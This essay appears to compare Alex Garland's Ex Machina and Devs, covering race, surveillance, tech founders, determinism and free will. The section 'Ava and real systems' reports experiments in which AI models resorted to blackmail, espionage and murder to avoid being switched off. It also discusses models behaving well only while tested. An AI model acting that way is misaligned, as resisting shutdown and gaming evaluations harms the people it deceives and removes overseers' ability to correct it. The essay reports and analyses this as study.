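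Micheline thinks the stereotype does serve a purpose, because it fools Caleb. He expects an Asian servant to be docile and to speak little English, so he doesn't suspect that Kyoko is a robot. When she begins to undress in front of him, he assumes she is offering sex. Micheline thinks she was trying to show him that she was a robot, and she does later reveal herself this way. Micheline still objects that Kyoko and the other women of colour end up dead or stripped for parts so that a white woman can go free. Samantha Schoeman, in *Techno-Orientalism in Science Fiction*, puts Kyoko at the centre of the story and argues that the way Garland filmed her helps construct the stereotype.

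Asked about race in a Cinematic Essential interview that Chang quotes, Garland said the only point he knew he was making about it concerned the tropes around Kyoko, who "as a robot, isn't Asian". Chang replies that race is not biological, and that people with power assign it to others, as both Nathan and Garland did to Kyoko. Garland's answer also conflicts with what he says about gender. If Ava's appearance is enough to make "she" the right word, Kyoko's should be enough to make her Asian.

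Garland's other defence is that Nathan may be acting. In The Austin Chronicle's *The Human Condition* (2015), Garland said that Nathan presents himself as predatory and sinister so that Caleb will want to save Ava, although the predator is also "contained in him to a degree". This could explain the shouting at dinner, but not easily the footage of Jade, which Nathan recorded before Caleb arrived, or the bodies he keeps in his bedroom.

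### The film's influence

Garland and his effects team worked hard to make Ava look unlike earlier film robots. He explained in PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018) that a little gold made people think of C-3PO, metallic surfaces suggested *Metropolis*, and white plastic suggested *I, Robot*. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2015, marketers used Vikander's picture for a Tinder profile named Ava, which chatted with real users before sending them to the film's Instagram page. Garland says he knew nothing about it. In 2025, readers of The New York Times voted the film the 142nd best of the century.

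The film also interested some AI researchers. According to The Independent's *Alex Garland's 'Ex Machina'*, Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, approached Garland after a screening for scientists and suggested dinner. Shanahan told the New Statesman that he hoped people would see the film and then argue in the pub about the morality of AI. He later used his name for Nathan's test in a paper on chatbots that he wrote with colleagues.

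All this shows that people remember the film and use it to talk about AI, but not that it changed what anyone believes. To find that out, researchers would have to ask viewers about AI before and after they saw the film, and compare their answers with those of people who watched something else. Asking fans alone would not be enough, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to watch films about it. Garland told Gizmodo that *Her*, *Transcendence* and other AI films of the time grew out of existing unease about technology companies, whose devices hold a lot of information about people who don't understand the devices.

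Ava is also one of many well-known fictional AIs. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with planting the idea of an uncontrollable machine in the public mind in 1968. She also discusses the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Samantha from *Her*, but not Ava.

Garland told Engadget that *Ex Machina* perhaps "doesn't help", because it may lead people to expect AIs to be human-like, and he thought they probably wouldn't be. His concern is reasonable, since someone who has learned from Ava to be wary of a beautiful robot may be less wary of a program without a face.

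### Ava and real systems

By 2025 researchers had seen behaviour similar to Ava's in real AI models. Stone reports that in experiments, sophisticated models have resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder to avoid being switched off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind these models, told her that many experiments show AI "having a sense of self-preservation". Stone also reports that experts overwhelmingly agree such systems are not sentient. If they are right, a machine can manipulate people to protect itself without feeling anything.

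These experiments share a problem with Nathan's. He gave Ava a threat, a man she could exploit and only one way out, so her escape showed what she could do when cornered but little about how she would behave otherwise. Researchers who confront a model with its own shutdown have similar trouble interpreting what it does. Ava's remark about behaving differently when unobserved points to the opposite problem, which is that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test but not afterwards.

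Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in humans and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Stone another explanation for the bad behaviour. Models learn from text that includes many stories about rogue AIs, and in the right scenario they may start to play the part. If so, stories like Ava's could influence machines as well as people. Mitchell also asked what difference it would make to the victims whether a model felt threatened or was only playing a role. It would make little difference to them, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the behaviour. Removing such stories from the training data might stop a model from imitating them, but would do much less if the model resisted shutdown for some other reason.

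## What do the two works say about tech founders, personal data and free will?

Like the models Mitchell described, Ava learned from material that people had produced for other reasons. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan says that his competitors used search queries to find out what people were thinking about and sell them things. He realised that queries also showed how people think, and he used them to build Ava's mind. To teach her speech and facial expressions, he switched on the cameras and microphones of almost every mobile phone in the world without the users' knowledge and sent the recordings through his search engine, Blue Book. He says the phone makers knew, but could not accuse him without admitting that they were doing it themselves. Ava uses what she learned from these recordings when she tells Caleb that his expressions show he is attracted to her.

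Nathan also uses Caleb's data against him. The staff contest was a pretence, and Nathan chose Caleb because his searches revealed a decent man with no family and no girlfriend. Caleb asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from the pornography Caleb had looked at, and Nathan doesn't deny it.

Garland told Scientific American in 2015 that the AI films of the time had "nothing to do with AIs" and expressed anxiety about surveillance. While he was raising money for *Ex Machina*, one person involved in the financing doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather surveillance data. Garland was amazed that this person could accept a walking, talking robot but not the phone. After production had begun, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed mass collection of phone and internet data. The leak made Nathan's scheme easier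 to believe, but the documents mainly concerned governments and did not show that any company boss had done the same.

The remark is too sweeping as an account of Garland's own film. *Ex Machina* grew out of an argument about consciousness, and most of the film is about Ava's mind. Surveillance explains Nathan's part much better than it explains the film as a whole.

Garland also wanted to show how technology companies talk to their customers. He told NPR that he modelled Nathan's "dude" and "bro" on companies that act like a friend at the bar while they take your money and "rifle through your address book". He thought people had become too relaxed about this. He had grown up with 1970s films in which governments and corporations were the enemy, and he told Gizmodo that the Snowden story "should have been another Watergate". People of about 20 whom he met in online games, not much younger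 than the 26-year-old Caleb, guarded their identities much less than he did. He guessed that they had given up their privacy on social media and never suffered for it, though he admitted that he might be out of touch.

### Garland on tech leaders since 2015

In 2015 Garland was wary of technology companies but wanted them to succeed. He compared them to NASA in the 1960s because they were doing work he "desperately" wanted done. He was pleased that they were spending huge sums on projects such as DeepMind, but he thought anything so powerful needed watching, even if it was doing nothing bad at the time. He told Motherboard that he distrusted people much more than AIs.

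Garland told Gizmodo that a few of the people he met through the film seemed to be pursuing immortality through their work, perhaps by downloading themselves. One person in robotics was so worried about a future shaped by AI that they considered advising their children not to have children, yet continued the research.

By the time *Devs* came out in March 2020, Garland was comparing tech companies to cults. In The A.V. Club's *Devs creator Alex Garland on Silicon Valley’s “cult” vibe*, he said product launches felt like church and that both staff and customers were drinking a lot of Kool-Aid, meaning they believed uncritically. He conceded that Silicon Valley's belief in its own importance was perhaps "not that illusory". He had toured Google's quantum laboratories for the series and, according to Quartz, came away with more appreciation for the individual researchers but not for the company.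 He told Quartz that Wall Street at least "wears its capitalism proudly", in expensive suits, whereas Silicon Valley poses as a man of the people. He said many of its companies had the wealth and power of nation-states and paid hardly any tax.

Garland also complained that spring that people mistake successful entrepreneurs for geniuses. In Den of Geek's *Devs*, an interview about the first episodes, he argued that this admiration stops outsiders from looking hard at what the company is doing. In *Alex Garland breaks down his allegory for tech companies and wayward science*, Weiss quotes him as saying that monarchies have crept back into the world through tech corporations and may now need to be constrained.

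He was harsher still in spring 2025, when he told BroBible that the problem was the people bringing AI in, "not actually AI itself". He said they held more power than politicians, answered to nobody and saw themselves as messianic or even "quasi sort of divine". In June, in Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), he spoke of an "intense dislike" of tech companies and their leaders. He was particularly scornful of rich men who took their money as proof of their brilliance and then adopted religious-sounding theories that put them "in the Jesus role", such as the idea that we live in a simulation.

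Garland's worry about unchecked power hardly changed between 2015 and 2025, but he came to think much less of the people who hold it. In 2015 he told NPR that men like Nathan "truly are extremely intelligent" and that one simply had to accept it. His account of how *Devs* began also changed. He told Fortune (2020) that it started with his attempt to understand quantum mechanics, but in 2025 he said it came from dismay at the stupidity and arrogance of men like Nathan, together with a love of science. Both accounts can be true, but the anger is much more prominent in the later one.

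Courts, regulators and sometimes shareholders can restrain tech leaders, so Garland exaggerates when he says they answer to nobody. But they do make decisions affecting millions of people who never voted for them, and that is enough to support his argument that somebody should constrain them. He hasn't said in any detail who should do it or how.

### Forest and Amaya

Nathan is a real inventor, but Forest, the founder in *Devs*, needs other people to make his machine work. Lyndon, the young programmer who improves it, says that Forest is an entrepreneur, not a genius. Garland told Uproxx in *Alex Garland On Creating ‘Devs’* that this line is central to part of the argument.

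Forest also has the modest manner that Garland finds misleading. He wears plaid shirts and lives in an ordinary house without a fence. In an early scene he eats a box of undressed salad while Sergei nervously presents his work. The script had him eating a pastry, which Garland saw as arrogant, but Nick Offerman, who plays Forest, suggested the salad. Garland told Uproxx after the finale that the sneakers and hoodies of California were "masking all the naked capitalism". Meanwhile, Forest's head of security murders people, and a statue of his dead daughter, Amaya, stands taller than the redwoods on the company's campus. Garland wanted to show the scale on which a man with unlimited money could express his devotion, and he found the statue funny.

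The company's religious side becomes explicit in the finale, when Forest tells Lily that the "v" in Devs is a Roman "u", so the project's real name is Deus, Latin for God. Garland regards the two works as companion pieces. Nathan acts like a god by creating a new form of life, while Forest and his chief designer, Katie, try to create a god in the form of a machine that knows everything.

Garland is gentler with the staff. In *Cracking the quantum code*, a review for Physics World, Gardner (2020) thought the other members of the Devs team were odd but not caricatures, and Forest was the only "type" under attack. This matches the distinction Garland drew after his visit to Google. But the team keeps Forest's secrets and builds the machine for him, and Katie helps to cover up a murder, so the researchers are less innocent than that distinction suggests.

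Sebastián-Martín (2021), in *Silicon Valley as Cult?*, raises the more serious objection that *Devs* both mocks and encourages the worship of technology. The series exposes Amaya as a cult and Forest as a false prophet, but Forest still delivers a heaven. It also lingers on the beautiful golden laboratory, with music that sounds almost religious, until viewers may share the characters' awe. Sebastián-Martín connects this with the writer Cory Doctorow's point that critics of technology companies often believe the companies' own boasts about controlling people through data.

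In This Song Is So Sick's *'Devs' Creator Alex Garland Breaks Down the Series Finale*, Garland said he wanted the scientific heart of the story to look weird and poetic because people too often present science as dry. That is a good reason to make physics beautiful, but in *Devs* Forest controls the physics research. The objection is strongest at the end, when Forest and Lily wake up inside the simulation with the people they had lost. Garland calls this a happy ending because "people who are dead don't have to stay dead", but it also gives a founder whose company killed to protect its secret roughly what he wanted. The series does leave some doubt, since Forest admits that other versions of him and Lily will have lives closer to hell. Sebastián-Martín finds the series' ambivalence valuable and does not want viewers to reject *Devs* for it.

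### How the machine is supposed to work

Garland said in 2020 that the arrival of big data "feels like it is stripping us of our agency", and the machine in *Devs* is an extreme version of that loss of agency. He explained the idea to City on a Hill Press, a student newspaper in Santa Cruz, with an example from astronomy. An astrophysicist can use the masses of the Earth and the Sun and the attraction between them to predict where the Earth will be in 104 years. Garland asked how good such predictions could become if the data included people.

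The Devs machine starts with the present state of some piece of matter, works out what its surroundings must be like, and carries on outwards and through time. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the determinism on which this depends as a formula. If U₀ is the complete state of the universe at one time, the laws of nature supply a function f that gives exactly one state at any later time t:

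U_t = f(U₀)

Anyone who knew U₀ and f, and could do the calculation, would know the future. To recover the past, the machine must also run f backwards, which is possible only if no two pasts lead to the same present.

Even if the universe is deterministic, no machine inside it could be sure of having enough data to predict the future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that a list of facts about the present fixes the future only if the list is complete. Suppose the machine has recorded every particle within a billion kilometres. A burst of radiation from much farther away could still arrive tomorrow and change what happens. Nothing travels faster than light, so no warning could arrive before the radiation. Astrophysicists can ignore most such influences because they barely move a planet, but they might easily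 change what one person does.

### Forest's one world and Lyndon's many

Quantum mechanics, the physics of matter at the smallest scale, gives only the probabilities of different results, and physicists disagree about what explains them. Forest insists on pilot-wave theory, in which a wave guides particles along definite paths, so there is one world with one fixed course. He believes that his phone call to his wife caused the crash that killed her and their daughter, and in such a world he could not have avoided making the call.

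Lyndon's many-worlds version gives the machine clear sound. But the girl on the screen may now differ from Forest's daughter by as little as a hair, and Forest will not accept that. Garland may have been more sympathetic to Lyndon's view. He told City on a Hill Press that his most important source was *The Fabric of Reality* by David Deutsch, a physicist and leading defender of many worlds.

Den of Geek described Lyndon's version as nondeterministic, but The Conversation, in an article on the philosophy of *Devs*, explains that many-worlds is deterministic too. The laws of physics produce all the branches, and each is as inevitable as a single world would be. Forest doesn't need pilot-wave theory to escape blame, because on either theory the man who made the phone call could not have done anything else. But many-worlds does threaten Forest's hope of getting back exactly the same child.

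That hope also conflicts with Forest's determinism. Garland confirmed in the finale interview that Forest planned to enter the simulation and live the same life again without making the call. But if the past fixed the call, removing it would require changing something earlier or breaking the laws of nature. Forest's paradise would then differ from what really happened, which is his objection to Lyndon's version.

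### Could a quantum computer prove determinism?

Garland leans towards determinism, although he describes any position he could take as "only like a belief system". He argues that everything physical happens through cause and effect, and that brains are physical, so people's decisions must be caused too. He told Den of Geek that a decision settled by a quantum event in the brain would be like a roll of the dice, so the person would not control it either.

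Garland's point about dice is a good argument against free will, but it doesn't support determinism. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so we can't be certain that everything happens through cause and effect. If Garland is right about the dice, though, he doesn't need determinism, because free will is doubtful whether or not the universe is deterministic.

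Garland finds the idea that people have no free will compassionate. He told Engadget in 2020 that people without free will would still love and fear things, but might be readier to forgive, and might try to rehabilitate criminals instead of punishing them for something they "didn't decide to do". He also suggested that a quantum computer that modelled quantum reality well enough could "prove in a definitive way" whether the world is deterministic.

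The computer in Devs could not show which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right simply by modelling quantum mechanics well. Pilot-wave theory, many-worlds and the usual textbook account, in which results are random, all predict the same probabilities for experiments. Suppose the computer works out that an atom has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, and tests on a million such atoms agree. In pilot-wave theory, hidden details determined what each atom did. In many-worlds, each atom both decayed and survived, and in the textbook account, nothing determined the result. The computer's success supports all three equally. A few rival theories change the equations and predict slightly different results, so experiments can test them. But because these three make the same predictions, Lyndon could not, in reality, sharpen the picture by switching between them.

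The machine in *Devs* is much more impressive because it shows single events before they happen. If a real machine could consistently predict which atoms would decay, that would be strong evidence against pure chance. But none of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics allows anyone to build one. Even in pilot-wave theory, where hidden details determine when an atom decays, nobody can learn enough about them to make predictions more accurate than the usual odds allow.

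### Lily and the lamp

In Devs, Lily watches the machine's forecast that she will shoot Forest in the lift, and then throws the gun away. Katie later says that Lily "made a choice" and compares it to the original sin of disobedience. This could suggest that Lily has free will and that the universe is not deterministic.

A lamp could do the same thing. Suppose a computer must forecast at 11:59 whether a lamp will be on or off at noon, and it displays the answer to a sensor on the lamp. An engineer has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the display shows, so either forecast will be wrong. More data or a faster processor won't help, because showing the forecast to the lamp makes it wrong. Yet the lamp isn't free or random, since it always responds in the same way to the same display. An observer who knew how both devices worked could predict exactly what each would do, without revealing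 the prediction to either.

Ismael uses a similar device with red and green lights. Rummens and Cuypers add that if the computer is programmed to display "off" whenever it can't find a consistent answer, it can compute that it will display "off" and that the lamp will come on. But it can't display the right answer, because doing so would make that answer wrong.

Lily is in the lamp's position. She has seen the forecast and wants to defy it. Her defiance proves the forecast false, but it does not show that anything in her brain escaped cause and effect. In Uproxx, Garland asked whether Lily acts freely or falls into "a new deterministic state" because she has been given extra information. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers think the puzzle sets a real limit on prediction from inside a deterministic universe. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that it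 shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it.

The example also helps explain why the machine had seemed infallible to Forest and Katie. If the engineer rewires the lamp to match the display, any forecast the computer displays will come true. Garland says in Den of Geek's *Devs Ending Explained* that the pair never tried to interfere with what they saw, and that he thought of Forest as a priest with doubts and Katie as one without. Forecasts about their own behaviour were poor tests of the machine because Forest and Katie were willing to act them out.

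Lily and Forest still die in the lift, because of Stewart. Garland agreed with Den of Geek that one could see this as the universe "refolding into a deterministic fate". That sounds more like fatalism, the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism does not pull events back towards an earlier forecast. If Stewart had changed his mind, Lily and Forest would have lived.

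Lily may have acted freely even if the past determined what she did. Compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be true, usually define a free action by its source. In the version described in The Conversation, people are free when they can act on their desires, unlike an addict who takes a drug while wishing not to. Lily fits this definition because she didn't want to shoot Forest and threw away the gun. Opponents reply that if events before her birth fixed her desires, she isn't ultimately responsible for them. Compatibilists accept that nobody chooses all their desires, but they don't think responsibility requires choosing them all.

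If the compatibilists are right, Forest is wrong to look to determinism for an excuse. He made the phone call freely, but he neither intended nor foresaw the crash, and that is a good reason not to blame him for murder. He did mean to have Sergei stopped, and determinism would not excuse him for that killing. Garland's more forgiving view would spare Forest blame for both the crash and Sergei's death. Applied consistently, it would also spare the real tech leaders Garland finds so contemptible, although he could still want their power limited, because that requires only that they are dangerous.
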